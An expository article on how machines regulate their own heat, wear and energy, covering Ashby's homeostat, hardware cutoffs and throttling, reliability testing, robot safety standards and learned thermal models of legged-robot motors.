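# Self-regulation in artificial agents: can a machine learn its own limits for heat, damage and resource use?

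## What does it mean for a machine to regulate itself?

A machine regulates itself when it acts to hold its own temperature, stored energy, wear or spending within the range where it can keep working. Steam engines and heaters did this for one quantity at a time long before computers existed. Robots, computers and software agents can be harmed in more ways, and researchers are now trying to have them learn some of this regulation.

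The Unitree Go2 is a four-legged robot with twelve joint motors, and it shuts down when any of them reaches about 86 °C. *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion* (Ségas, Opra and colleagues, 2026) reports that a standard Go2 walking at one metre per second in a 27 °C room stopped after about two hours, with charge still in its battery. Carrying 5 kg on its back and using a learned walking controller, it stopped after 19 minutes.

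### Set points, tolerances and limits

Homeostasis is the process by which a living body keeps its internal conditions roughly steady while its surroundings change. Body temperature is the standard example. When it rises, the skin flushes and sweats and the metabolism slows; when it falls, the muscles shiver and the hairs stand up to trap air. Each response counteracts the change that triggered it, which engineers call negative feedback. A thermostat on a water bath also uses negative feedback, turning the heat up when the water cools and down when it warms.

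A self-regulating machine must respond to a change in the direction that counteracts it. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, in *Design for a Brain* (1952), showed this by tracing the loop of causes in a gas-heated thermostat. A rise in temperature swells a capsule, which moves a lever, which turns a gas tap. The tap sets the flow of gas, the flow sets the size of the flame, and the flame heats the capsule. If any one of these six links is reversed, a small rise in temperature makes the flame larger, and the temperature keeps climbing. A working thermostat set at 37 °C and pushed to 40 °C might then stay between 36 and 40 °C. Ashby could give no upper limit for the faulty one without bringing in some other fact, such as the melting point of its solder.

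The 37 °C in this example is a set point, the value that a regulator tries to hold. The melting point of the solder is a tolerance, which is how far a quantity can go before the machine suffers harm or stops working. Tolerances depend on the hardware, so changing a setting doesn't change them. A limit is the value that a designer or a controller enforces, normally with some margin inside the tolerance. The Go2's 86 °C is a limit, and we can't tell from its shutdown rule how much heat the motors could stand.

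Ashby used the term essential variables for the quantities that must stay within limits for an animal to survive. Systolic blood pressure is one, because a man soon dies if his drops from 120 mm of mercury to 30, whereas cutting his hair from four inches to one has no such effect. Ashby defined behaviour as adaptive if it keeps the essential variables within their physiological limits. A robot's essential variables would include motor temperature and battery charge. A software agent has no body of its own to overheat, so the nearest equivalent is a budget of money or computing time.

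A regulator can react before a variable reaches the limit of what the system tolerates, as happens with blood sugar. By Ashby's figures, the adrenal glands respond when glucose falls to about 0.07 per cent, and the tissues begin to starve only when it falls below about 0.06 per cent.

A machine can also be within its limits but already bound to exceed them. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) formalize this in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. They call the acceptable joint states of an agent and its surroundings the good set. For a thermostat, this might be every state in which the room is between 19 and 25 °C. A regulating set is a non-empty collection of states within the good set from which every next step stays in the collection. If one exists, the agent counts as a good regulator, and a system that starts in that set stays within bounds indefinitely. A motor at 85 °C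 halfway up a steep climb is within an 86 °C limit, but if it is going to pass 86 °C a minute later, no regulating set contains its current state.

### Ashby's homeostat

In 1948 Ashby built a machine, the homeostat, to show that a regulator could find a working arrangement for itself. It had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. Each unit regulated the angle of its own magnet, with the central position as the goal. A wire on the magnet dipped into a trough of water with an electrode at either end. The wire picked up a voltage that depended on the magnet's angle, and this voltage controlled the unit's output current. That current ran through coils in the other three units and turned their magnets. Each magnet's movement therefore affected all the others, and a disturbance to one came back to it through the rest.

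Whether the magnets settled depended on their connections. Each incoming current passed through a switch that set its direction and a control that set how much of it reached the coil. With some combinations of settings, the four magnets returned to the centre whenever Ashby pushed one aside, while with others they swung outward faster and faster.

The machine was unusual because it had a second loop on top of this one. Ashby could route the inputs through stepping switches, one per unit, with 25 positions each. Each position had its own connection values, which he took from a published table of random numbers. While a magnet stayed within about 45° of the centre, its switch did nothing. Beyond that angle, the output current was strong enough to close a relay, and the switch stepped from position to position until the magnet came back. The four switches together gave 25⁴ = 390,625 ways of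 wiring the machine.

Ashby called the property ultrastability. An ordinary stable system corrects disturbances by one fixed rule. An ultrastable system also replaces that rule when a variable reaches its bound, and keeps the first new rule that prevents this. The system searches blindly, and each new rule is merely different from the last.

The homeostat still found stable settings. In a run with a single unit, Ashby reversed a connection by hand. The magnet moved past its limit, the switch advanced one step, and the new setting happened to be stable. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed before the machine reached a stable fourth. In another run, he tied two magnets together with a glass fibre, a complication he had not thought of when he built the machine. The homeostat found settings that were stable with the fibre in place, and it became unstable again when he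 removed the fibre.

Ashby compared the homeostat with an aircraft's automatic pilot. If a mechanic connects an ordinary autopilot to the ailerons the wrong way round, it deepens every roll and never corrects the error. An ultrastable autopilot would also deepen the roll at first, but would try other connections once the roll passed a set limit.

An aircraft may not have enough height for many such trials. The method's main condition is therefore that the bound that triggers a change must lie far enough inside the tolerance to leave time for failures. Ashby made a similar point about animals, whose behaviour must start to change before the essential variables reach the extremes compatible with life. But the homeostat did not set this margin itself. Ashby fixed the bound at 45°, which marked the current at which a relay closes, not any danger to the magnet, and the machine could rewire everything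 except that bound.

Ashby wrote that changing the bounds would make the same mechanism seek a different goal. His list of what an animal's genes must supply to make it ultrastable included the choice of essential variables and the relation between their limits and the trigger. Natural selection set these over many generations in animals, while Ashby set them himself in the homeostat.

### Does a regulator need a model?

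The homeostat contained no description of its own workings and changed only after something went wrong. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, considered this kind of control primitive and used a cow to explain why. A centre in the cow's brain raises heat production only after the blood has cooled. But when icy air blows past, nerves in the skin detect the cause directly, and the blood temperature rises without falling first. Regulation that responds to errors always leaves some variation, while regulation that responds to their causes can in principle be perfect.

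The good regulator theorem states that, among the regulators that make the outcome as predictable as possible, the simplest choose each action as a fixed function of the regulated system's state. The theorem does not prove that a regulator must contain a model in the usual sense, because a function that gives the same action in every state also qualifies.

A regulator can also make an outcome predictable without making it safe. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* repeats the example of a thermostat that drives a room to 350 °F (about 177 °C) with near certainty. That thermostat would score well on the theorem's measure of success. Virgo and colleagues prove a repaired version of the theorem, in which an observer can interpret every good regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings, but they concede that these beliefs may be trivial, as with a doorstop. They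 also treat the set of acceptable states as something that an observer or designer imposes. On that account, without further assumptions, analysing a regulator's dynamics cannot reveal which states ought to count as acceptable.

### Reinforcement learning

Ashby used random switching, but researchers now often teach robots behaviours through reinforcement learning, a method of trial and error guided by a score. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the process as a loop. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions from observations, often a neural network, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. The agent may observe only part of the state. For example, a walking robot's policy might receive the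 joint angles but no information about the heat inside the motors.

Rewards that come later usually count for less. If r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later and so on, the agent maximises the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. As *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains, a small γ makes the agent concentrate on immediate rewards and a large one gives more weight to the future. Even a γ that looks close to 1 can be short-sighted for a fast machine. Take a robot that chooses an action fifty times a second, with γ = 0.99. A reward ten seconds away lies 500 steps ahead, and 0.99⁵⁰⁰ is about 0.007, so it counts for less than one per cent of the same reward now. A motor that needs 19 minutes to overheat is far beyond that horizon, and a penalty for the shutdown would have almost no influence on the steps that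 led to it.

Learning by trial and error also takes many failures, and a real robot can withstand only a few, so researchers do most of the training in simulation. Ségas and colleagues trained their walking policies for up to 15,000 rounds of practice and correction on simulated stairs, slopes and other terrain, with loads from zero to 5 kg, and only then put the finished policy on the robot. A simulated robot can fall thousands of times without damage. But it can overheat only if somebody has written a model of heat into the training, and whoever does so must know the temperature at which the real robot would burn out.

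The reward partly serves the same function as the relay in the homeostat, because it encodes the designer's view of which states are good and bad. This is true even when the designer ties the reward to the machine's internal needs, such as recharging a low battery, rather than to an outside task.

### Three things that "learning" can mean

The claim that a machine has learned its limits can refer to any of three tasks, and success at one is no evidence of success at another.

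A machine may learn to estimate how hot, worn or depleted it is now, and perhaps how hot it will be in ten minutes. Engineers can often check these estimates against instrument readings. Ségas and colleagues fitted a model of heat flow in the Go2 robot that predicts the temperatures of all twelve motors with an average error below 1 °C, both on runs held out of the fitting and on a second robot. The model alone does not change how the robot walks.

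A machine may instead learn to respect a limit that someone else has set. It has to find behaviour that does the job without crossing the limit, and an experimenter can measure success by counting the crossings. The homeostat did this with its 45° limit. The Go2 did it too, once the same researchers had trained a policy that kept every motor below the shutdown temperature until the battery was empty. That policy received no temperature readings, which shows that a machine can respect a limit without sensing how close it is to that limit while acting. The researchers had used their heat model to compute the reward during training.

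The third task is to learn where harm begins when nobody has supplied the limit. Neither the Go2's heat model nor its walking policy does this. Even a heat model accurate to a hundredth of a degree would not show whether a motor can survive 95 °C. Evidence about the limit comes from damage, or from a precursor, which is a measurable sign that damage is coming.

Ashby proposed identifying the essential variables of a species by starting many animals from many disturbed states and noting which disturbances fade and which grow until the animal has become very different from what it was. An observer with a supply of animals can learn a good deal this way. It is much harder for an individual machine to identify its own essential variables, because an individual that goes too far has no later chance to use the result.

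## How do built-in cutoffs work, and who sets their numbers?

The makers of most machines determine where harm begins, mainly by ageing and destroying other units of the same design. They build the resulting limits into cutoffs, so the machine does not have to learn them. A cutoff is a fixed mechanism that reduces power or stops the machine when some quantity crosses its limit, whatever the controller commands. A robot usually has several, which differ in what they sense and how fast they act.

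### From the thermal fuse to the watchdog

The simplest cutoff is the thermal fuse, a small sealed part that sits against a motor winding, a heater or a battery pack. In a common design, a pellet inside it melts at a fixed temperature and a spring then pulls the electrical contacts apart. The fuse responds only to its own temperature, so it can take seconds or minutes to trip, depending on how quickly heat reaches it. It works once, and somebody has to replace it before the machine can run again. Designers therefore choose a melting point well above normal running temperatures and keep the fuse for faults that should never happen.

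Processors have a milder form of protection that acts earlier, which Intel (2026) describes in the datasheet for its Core Series 3 chips. Sensors on the chip compare its temperature with a maximum that Intel calibrates at the factory. A computer maker can make the protection start at a lower temperature but can't raise the maximum. When a sensor reaches the threshold, a control circuit lowers the clock frequency and voltage so that the chip produces less heat. Engineers call this throttling, and it slows the running program without stopping it.

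If the chip is still too hot at its lowest frequency and voltage, the circuit starts switching the clock off and on. In each 32-microsecond cycle, the cores work for 8 microseconds and pause for 24.

Throttling needs hysteresis, meaning that the protection switches off at a different point from where it switched on. If a fan started at 80 °C and stopped as soon as the temperature fell below 80 °C, a chip hovering around that temperature would turn it on and off continually. If the fan stops only at 75 °C, it stays on or off for longer. Intel adds a small amount of hysteresis to the clock switching for this reason, along with a timer that must run out before normal operation resumes.

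A second mechanism, the thermal trip, takes over if throttling fails, for example because the cooler has come loose. Intel gives its threshold as about 125 °C, far enough above normal temperatures to prevent false alarms. At that point the processor stops executing instructions and signals the rest of the computer through a dedicated pin. Intel's sensors elsewhere in the system have "hot" and "cool" trip points that only notify the software and, as a last stage, a "catastrophic" one that Intel says powers the system down unconditionally.

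The last layer has to work when everything above it has failed, including the software. A crashed program cannot respond to a warning, and a program with a bug may respond wrongly. An older Intel datasheet describes a trip temperature that users cannot change and software cannot see, and the trip acts regardless of what the processor is doing. The last layer may also have to act quickly. Another older Intel datasheet describes a processor that raises a critical flag when throttling has been active for more than 20 milliseconds without bringing the temperature down. Intel recommended removing power within half a second of that flag to prevent permanent damage. A hardware trip also works the same way whether the controller above it is a few lines of code or a neural network that has learned the wrong behaviour.

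Electric motors need different protection, because a winding can heat up long before a sensor on the motor's casing detects it. The electronics that drive the motor therefore measure current, usually thousands of times a second. Torque rises roughly in proportion to current, but the heat produced in the winding rises with the square of the current, so a motor carrying three times its rated current produces nine times the heat.

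A motor drive commonly enforces two current limits. One protects the power transistors, and a comparison circuit can switch them off within microseconds of a short circuit. The other protects the winding and allows brief overloads, such as the burst of torque a robot needs to stand up. For this second limit, the drive subtracts the square of the rated current from the square of the actual current, adds up the difference over time, and cuts the current back to the rated value when the total reaches a preset allowance. If a motor rated at 10 amperes is allowed 30 amperes for two seconds, the allowance is (30² − 10²) × 2 = 1,600. The same allowance permits 20 amperes for just over five seconds. The drive calculates heating from the current and doesn't measure temperature, so a motor that starts out hot can overheat without exceeding the allowance.

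In a lithium-ion battery pack, a management circuit measures the voltage of each cell, the current, and the temperature at several points. It disconnects the charger if any cell rises much above its usual maximum of 4.2 volts, and disconnects the load if any cell falls below a minimum, often between 2.5 and 3 volts. The circuit has to check cells individually because the weakest reaches its limit first, and the pack's total voltage can hide this. Typical circuits wait about a second before acting on overcharging, which does harm slowly, but cut off a short circuit in under a millisecond. The circuit also needs hysteresis, a gap between the voltages at which it disconnects and reconnects the load, because a cell's voltage recovers when the load is gone and a single threshold would reconnect the load at once.

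A watchdog timer guards against a fault in the controller itself. It is a counter that runs down continuously, and the control program must reset it at regular intervals, from a few milliseconds to a few seconds apart. If the program hangs, the counter reaches zero and the watchdog restarts the processor or switches off the motors. The watchdog detects only missed resets, so it does not stop a program that computes dangerous commands but still resets the counter on schedule.

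### How manufacturers find the numbers

Much of the damage that heat does to electronics happens at every temperature, only faster when the part is hot. Atoms migrate and insulating layers break down even below a limit such as 100 °C. A manufacturer therefore needs to know how long a part will last at a given temperature. The answer may be ten years, which is too long to wait, and failures are also rare. NASA gives this as the reason why the semiconductor industry tests parts at elevated stress and then extrapolates the results to normal conditions.

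The calculation rests on the Arrhenius equation, which chemists use for the effect of temperature on the speed of a reaction. The rate of ageing is proportional to exp(−Eₐ/kT). Here T is the absolute temperature in kelvins and k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin. Eₐ is the activation energy, a measure of how strongly the ageing process depends on temperature. Dividing the rate in the test by the rate in normal use gives the acceleration factor:

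AF = exp[(Eₐ/k)(1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

where T₁ is the temperature in use and T₂ the temperature in the test.

Analog Devices' *Details of Reliability Calculations* uses an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts, a test at 125 °C and normal use at 55 °C. In kelvins, T₁ is 328.15 and T₂ is 398.15. The steps are:

- Eₐ/k = 0.7 / (8.617 × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 8,123
- 1/T₁ − 1/T₂ ≈ 0.0030474 − 0.0025116 = 0.0005358
- 8,123 × 0.0005358 ≈ 4.35
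- AF = exp(4.35) ≈ 78

An hour in the oven therefore ages the chip about as much as 78 hours of use, so the usual 1,000-hour test represents nearly nine years of use. A hotter oven shortens the test. Texas Instruments calculates that 300 hours at 150 °C correspond to about ten years at 53 °C. But a hotter test can also cause failures that would never occur in normal use.

The result depends heavily on the activation energy, which differs between kinds of damage. The same 1,000 hours would represent about two and a half years of use if the true value were 0.5 electronvolts, and 57 years if it were 1.0. Engineers estimate the value for each kind of damage by running parts to failure at several temperatures and comparing how long they last.

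The equation also shows how much faster a chip ages when its temperature limit is raised. With an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts, a chip at 65 °C ages about twice as fast as one at 55 °C, and a chip at 95 °C nearly twice as fast as one at 85 °C. Someone who raises a limit by ten degrees gets more work from the chip now but shortens its life, and no measurement can determine whether that is a good exchange.

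Many of these tests end without a single failure, and the manufacturer then has to work out how bad the chips could still be. Analog Devices calculates the failure rate as

χ² / (2 × N × H × AF)

where N is the number of chips, H the hours of testing and χ² a statistical value that depends on the number of failures and the confidence required. With no failures and 60 per cent confidence, χ² is about 1.83. If 1,000 chips survive 1,000 hours at 125 °C, the formula gives about 12 failures per billion hours of use. If only ten chips take the test and all survive, it gives about 1,190. The chips may be equally good, and the larger number reflects how little ten chips can show. A robot with only its own body to test is in a worse position still.

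Higher voltage, like higher temperature, shortens a chip's life. According to Microchip's *Definition of Terms*, raising the supply of one of the company's products from 1.15 to 1.25 volts cuts its qualified operating hours to 36.8% of the original figure, while lowering it to 1.05 volts multiplies them by 2.72. For the industrial version at 125 °C, the increase cuts the hours from 29,576 to about 10,900.

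The Arrhenius equation leaves out the damage caused by repeated heating and cooling. A chip, its solder and the circuit board expand by different amounts when they warm up, so repeated cycles strain the solder until it cracks. Engineers usually describe this with the Coffin–Manson relation, in which the number of cycles to failure falls as a power of the temperature swing. For solder the exponent is often around 2, so a part that swings by 80 °C survives roughly a quarter as many cycles as one that swings by 40 °C. A maximum temperature does not limit these swings, so a robot that repeatedly heats up to its limit and stops to cool may wear out its solder joints sooner than one that runs steadily at a moderate heat, even though it never crosses the limit.

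The designer then has to choose a margin. Suppose tests show that the weakest motors of some type are damaged when the winding exceeds 120 °C. The sensor sits on the casing, which is up to 10 °C cooler, and it may read 3 °C too low. The winding may also heat up by another 2 °C after the cutoff acts. Together these add up to 15 °C, so a limit above 105 °C at the sensor could let a motor be damaged. A cautious designer would set the limit lower to allow for ageing and untested conditions, but each degree of margin makes the robot stop or slow down earlier. Intel lets computer makers add margin by lowering the temperature at which throttling starts, but recommends against it for the sake of performance.

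### What safety standards require

Functional safety standards address the risk that a cutoff will fail to act, which would make even a well-chosen limit useless. The most general, IEC 61508 from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers all kinds of electronic and programmable safety systems. It requires developers to identify hazards, decide how far each safety function must reduce the risk, and show that the function achieves this. They must consider random hardware failures and mistakes in the design or software. The standard grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4.

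ISO 13849 applies similar reasoning to machinery, with performance levels from a to e. Each level corresponds to a range for the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, assigns levels to particular functions. The examples in the table come from the 2025 revision.

| Performance level | Probability of dangerous failure per hour | SIL | Example from ISO 10218:2025 |
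|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | none | |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 | Minimum for low-power (Class I) robots |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | Emergency stop |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 2 | Protective stop, reduced speed |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 | |

The protective stop, which a light curtain or similar device triggers automatically, needs a higher level than the emergency stop, which a person triggers by pressing a button. This is because people rely on the protective stop every time they approach the robot and use the emergency stop only as a backup. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, these levels are defaults that a designer may change after a more thorough risk assessment. The European Union recognised the revised standards in September 2026, so a manufacturer that follows them can presume its robot meets the corresponding requirements of EU machinery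 law.

The 2011 edition required level d for safety functions on all industrial robots, and a structure in which no single fault could disable the function. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) explains that the revision lets manufacturers use a simpler structure if the probability of dangerous failure stays below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or about one failure in 258 years of continuous running. The new Class I needs only level b. To qualify, a robot must have moving parts of no more than 10 kg, a top speed of at most 250 millimetres per second and a maximum force of at most 50 newtons, and its construction must guarantee these limits without any safety function.

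The 50-newton limit comes from tests at the University of Mainz, where researchers measured the pressure at which volunteers began to feel pain. It is below that point for every part of the body they studied. The procedure resembles the one for chips, except that the researchers stopped at pain, which comes before injury.

Ferraro and colleagues also describe a problem for companies that build a robot into a larger system. If a stop depends on a robot with level b and a gripper with level c working in series, and the exact failure rates are unknown, the combination can reach level b at most. None of these standards specifies the temperature at which a particular motor winding or chip fails, so the manufacturer still has to find that out.

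### When the cutoff is the problem

Cutting the power makes most factory robots safe, as long as brakes hold the arm in place. But a two-legged robot needs its motors to keep its balance, so it falls when the power is cut. Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, put the average humanoid at 163 cm and 66 kg, and warn that a robot this heavy could trap a small child or an elderly person when it collapses. They note that most existing robot standards are written for machines that are fixed in place or stable when standing still.

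A new standard for robots that balance actively is still a draft. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* defines them as robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. According to Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, work began in July 2025 and is expected to take three years.

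Some manufacturers already replace the sudden stop with a controlled one. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes Digit 5, a humanoid from the American company Agility Robotics. When it detects a person nearby, it can move away, stand still or lower itself into a seated position. Digit 5 is responding to a person rather than a hot motor, but an overheating robot could lower itself the same way if its leg motors had enough capacity left. The cutoff would then need an earlier warning stage and a delay of a few seconds before the final shutdown. The Go2's shutdown at 86 °C may save a motor, but if the robot is halfway up a staircase, it may fall and damage other parts.

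A fixed threshold also does not adjust for wear. An old battery cell has a higher internal resistance than a new one, so its voltage drops further when the motors draw current. It reaches the low-voltage cutoff and stops the robot while it still holds usable charge. In a motor, a fixed temperature limit can become too high with age. Years of heat make the insulation around the windings brittle, so a temperature that was harmless when the motor was new may later cause a short circuit. Factory calibration can allow for differences between new units but not for later wear.

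The limit can also be wrong from the start. In 2024, for example, computers with Intel's 13th and 14th generation desktop processors became unstable. Intel's diagnosis, in Hannaford's *Intel Core 13th and 14th Gen Desktop Instability Root Cause Update*, traced the fault to a clock tree circuit, part of the wiring that carries timing signals through a processor core. High voltage and temperature aged this circuit unusually fast and distorted the signals. The minimum voltage the chip needed to run reliably then shifted, which gave the problem its name, Vmin Shift Instability.

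Hannaford lists four causes. Some motherboards supplied more power than Intel's guidance allowed. The other three involved code, mostly Intel's own microcode, the low-level instructions built into a processor:

- One algorithm let the top-range i9 models stay in higher performance states even at high temperatures. Intel corrected it in June 2024.
- Another requested high voltages often enough and for long enough to cause the shift. Intel corrected it in August 2024.
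- Microcode and the motherboard's start-up software also requested raised voltages, especially while the computer was idle or doing light work. A further update in September 2024 addressed this.

Throttling and the thermal trip could offer little protection against the elevated voltage. Both respond to temperature, and an idle processor can be well below its temperature limit while it receives a harmful voltage. In a separate notice, Intel attributed the elevated voltage to incorrect requests from the algorithm that chose it.

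The excess voltage seems to have brought little benefit. When Hannaford compared the September update with the June one on an i9-14900K, performance differed by no more than the normal variation between runs. The updates could lower the voltage but could not reverse earlier ageing. Intel later issued another update after a limited number of reports about systems that had run for days under light load. Intel had confirmed the faulty voltage requests by analysing processors that customers returned, so even a manufacturer with its own test laboratories needed failures in the field to correct its numbers.

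## How does a machine know how hot it is and how much energy is left?

A cutoff with a well-chosen limit still depends on a correct measurement, and a sensor often can't provide one. A motor's thermometer usually sits on the housing, while most of the heat arises in the winding inside. The magnets on the rotor can overheat too, and *Thermal Neural Networks* (Kirchgässner, Wallscheid and Böcker, 2021) counts them among the parts that engineers cannot measure economically. Readings also arrive late. Ségas and colleagues found that the temperatures the Go2 reports lag behind the actual temperatures of its motors by about 12 seconds.

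Even an exact, immediate reading gives only the present temperature. A motor at 60 °C may settle at 62 °C or climb to 95 °C. To predict which, a machine needs a model of how heat enters and leaves the motor.

### A model of one motor

The simplest thermal model treats the whole motor as one lump with a single temperature. Qian, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*, start from this equation:

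C dT/dt = I²R − (T − Tₐ)/Rₜₕ

On the left, dT/dt is how fast the temperature T changes, and C is the heat capacity, the energy needed to warm the motor by one degree. Their product is the power that goes into warming the motor. The term I²R is the heat that a current I produces in a winding with electrical resistance R. The last term is the heat that escapes to surroundings at temperature Tₐ. Rₜₕ is the thermal resistance, the number of degrees hotter than its surroundings the motor must be to lose one watt.

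The temperature stops changing when heat escapes as fast as the current produces it. Setting dT/dt to zero gives this steady state:

T∞ = Tₐ + I²R × Rₜₕ

From a starting temperature T₀, the motor approaches it along an exponential curve:

T(t) = T∞ + (T₀ − T∞) exp(−t/τ), where τ = Rₜₕ × C

τ is the thermal time constant, the time the motor takes to cover about 63% of the way to its final temperature.

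A motor with a heat capacity of 400 joules per degree and a thermal resistance of 4 degrees per watt has a time constant of 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes. In a room at 25 °C, it will settle at 85 °C if the winding produces 15 watts of heat. About 15% more current raises the heat to 20 watts and the final temperature to 105 °C. After ten minutes, the motor is at 44 °C in the first case and 50 °C in the second. A thermometer shows a difference of only six degrees at that point, although the higher load will take the motor past 86 °C 38 minutes after starting and the lower load never will.

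Engineers find the two thermal constants by experiment. *RAIPAL* (2026) drove each joint of a humanoid arm with a constant current in a 20 °C room. The final temperature rise gives the thermal resistance, and the time taken to reach it gives the heat capacity. The constants can also be fitted to data from ordinary operation. *Olaf* (Müller, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) fitted the equation to 20 minutes of recordings from the neck of a walking robot that Disney modelled on its animated snowman. Over a further ten minutes not used for the fit, the model's average error was 1.87 °C. The fitted surrounding temperature was 44 °C, presumably because the neck sits inside a costume.

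Once fitted, a thermal model can estimate temperature for a long time without a thermometer. In *Thermal Recovery of Multi-Limbed Robots with Electric Actuators* (2019), a model of the left knee of Valkyrie, a NASA humanoid, used only a starting temperature of 25 °C and the actuator's effort from then on. Its predictions closely followed the measured temperatures of the motor core and the drive electronics throughout the experiment.

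Some researchers track a score based on motor load instead of a temperature. The robot in *Learning Agile Perceptive Traversal of Sparse 3D Structures for Humanoids* (2026) swings by its arms, which keeps its shoulders and elbows near their maximum torque. Each of these joints has a score between 0 and 1 that rises with load and falls over time. Any sustained load above 20% of the torque at which the motor stalls eventually brings the score to 1. The researchers had to observe real motor failures to estimate how fast the score should rise and fall, so it gives some indication of where trouble starts.

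### The thermal network of the Go2

The motors of a four-legged robot sit close together and heat one another, so Qian and colleagues consider separate single-motor models inaccurate for a walking robot. The usual remedy is to model heat flow with a network of lumps connected by thermal resistances. Wan, Lin and colleagues (2026) used one for another Unitree robot, the A1, in *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance*. Its mean squared error was below 2.5, or a typical error of at most 1.6 °C.

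Ségas and colleagues' network for the Go2 has 13 lumps, one for each of the twelve motors and one for the body. No sensor measures the body's temperature. Each motor receives heat from its winding, from friction and from its idling electronics. It loses heat to the air, to neighbouring motors and, in most cases, to the body. Walking faster improves the air cooling, though less for the rear legs. The researchers compared 1,129 versions of the network and found that accuracy stopped improving beyond 22 parameters.

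Many of the fitted values make sense given the robot's layout. The calf motor sits beside the thigh motor, and the two exchange 0.335 watts for each degree of difference between them, more than any other pair. The hip motors are deep in the torso and lose only 0.079 watts per degree to still air, less than half as much as the thigh motor.

These exchanges strongly affect the steady-state temperature. Suppose a front thigh motor produces ten extra watts of heat while the robot walks at one metre per second. If the motor could lose heat only to the air, the fitted values imply that it would become 37 °C hotter. Ségas and colleagues put the rise at roughly 20 °C, because the neighbours carry off much of the heat and become hotter themselves. In the first 20 seconds, the extra heat warms the motor by about half a degree.

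The data used to fit the network came from two runs of more than four hours each on a single robot. It walked at different speeds, stood with its legs splayed, carried 5 kg in various positions on its back and rested. The network was then tested on 21 other runs on two robots, about 39 hours in all, with several walking controllers and loads of up to 10 kg. The average error was below 1 °C, and no single run averaged more than 1.25 °C. Ten of these runs ended in a thermal shutdown, so the test covered the temperatures that matter most.

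Temperature records alone could not have produced this model. Doubling every heat source in the equations, every heat capacity and the ease with which heat flows along every path leaves the predicted temperatures unchanged. A robot that produces 40 watts and sheds heat easily can therefore have the same temperatures as one that produces 20 watts and sheds it half as easily. When the researchers fitted all 22 parameters to temperatures only, the idle power came out at 18 watts, although the robot actually draws 44. Friction came out at half its value in the main fit, and the model predicted new runs less accurately.

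Electrical measurements remove the ambiguity because they are in watts. The power drawn from the battery equals the idle power plus the heat in the windings plus the mechanical work. When the robot rests with its motors slack, the last two are practically zero, so the battery reading is the idle power. When it stands or walks, subtracting the idle power and the mechanical work from the reading leaves the winding heat. Comparing this heat with the squared torques gives 0.494 watts per squared newton-metre. The researchers fixed these electrical values first, then fitted the other 19 parameters to the temperatures.

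The finished network also gives the steady state of all the motors for any steady gait. Calculating it requires solving 13 linear equations, which takes microseconds. The researchers used the result to train their walking policy.

### Relearning the model during use

A model fitted only once describes the machine as it was when the model was fitted. Kawaharazuka, Hiraoka and colleagues compared a new motor with one that had been used for over half a year and no longer turned well (*Estimation and Control of Motor Core Temperature with Online Learning*, 2024; experiments first published in 2020). Under the same load, the motors' housing temperatures differed by about 15 °C after 90 seconds.

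The motors were the kind used in Musashi, a humanoid robot whose motors wind wires that act as muscles. The researchers modelled each motor as two lumps, a core and a housing, with a thermometer only on the housing. Datasheet values for the larger type give the core a time constant of about 2.5 seconds and the housing about five minutes. A pull of 200 newtons produces about 12 watts of heat in the winding, which makes the core about 14 °C hotter than the housing within seconds, long before the housing has warmed much.

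The program estimates the core temperature fifty times a second. To correct its model as it runs, it takes 30-second stretches of recent data, runs the model forward from the start of each, and compares the predicted housing temperature with the thermometer reading. It then adjusts five parameters slightly to reduce the error. Four describe how quickly the winding produces heat and how quickly heat moves through the motor, and the fifth is the surrounding temperature.

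In a simulation of a motor whose properties differed from the datasheet, the errors levelled off after about 20 minutes. The estimate of the surroundings stayed wrong, but the predicted core temperature moved closer to the true one. On the real motor, the housing predictions also improved. Its core had no sensor, so the evidence for core temperature, the quantity of most interest, comes from the simulation.

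Kirchgässner and colleagues estimated motor temperatures with heat-flow equations, and used small neural networks to estimate how the heat sources and thermal resistances in those equations vary with conditions such as speed and current. When checked against measured temperatures, a version with 64 parameters had a typical error of about 1.8 °C and a worst error of 5.84 °C.

More recent work estimates a motor's temperature from the resistance of its winding. The resistance of copper rises by about 0.39% per degree, so a controller that can infer resistance from voltage and current can also work out the temperature. Zhang, Zhang and Dinavahi (2026), in *Physics-Guided Inferencer-in-the-Loop Digital-Twin*, ran a 200-watt motor under load for half an hour and updated their model after each second of the recording. Every five minutes they also stopped the motor and measured the resistance directly.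 It rose by 4.1%, which corresponds to warming of about 10 °C, and the model tracked it with an error equivalent to about 1.5 °C. They let the model relearn the strength of the magnets at the same time, because magnets weaken as they warm and this would otherwise have distorted the resistance estimate.

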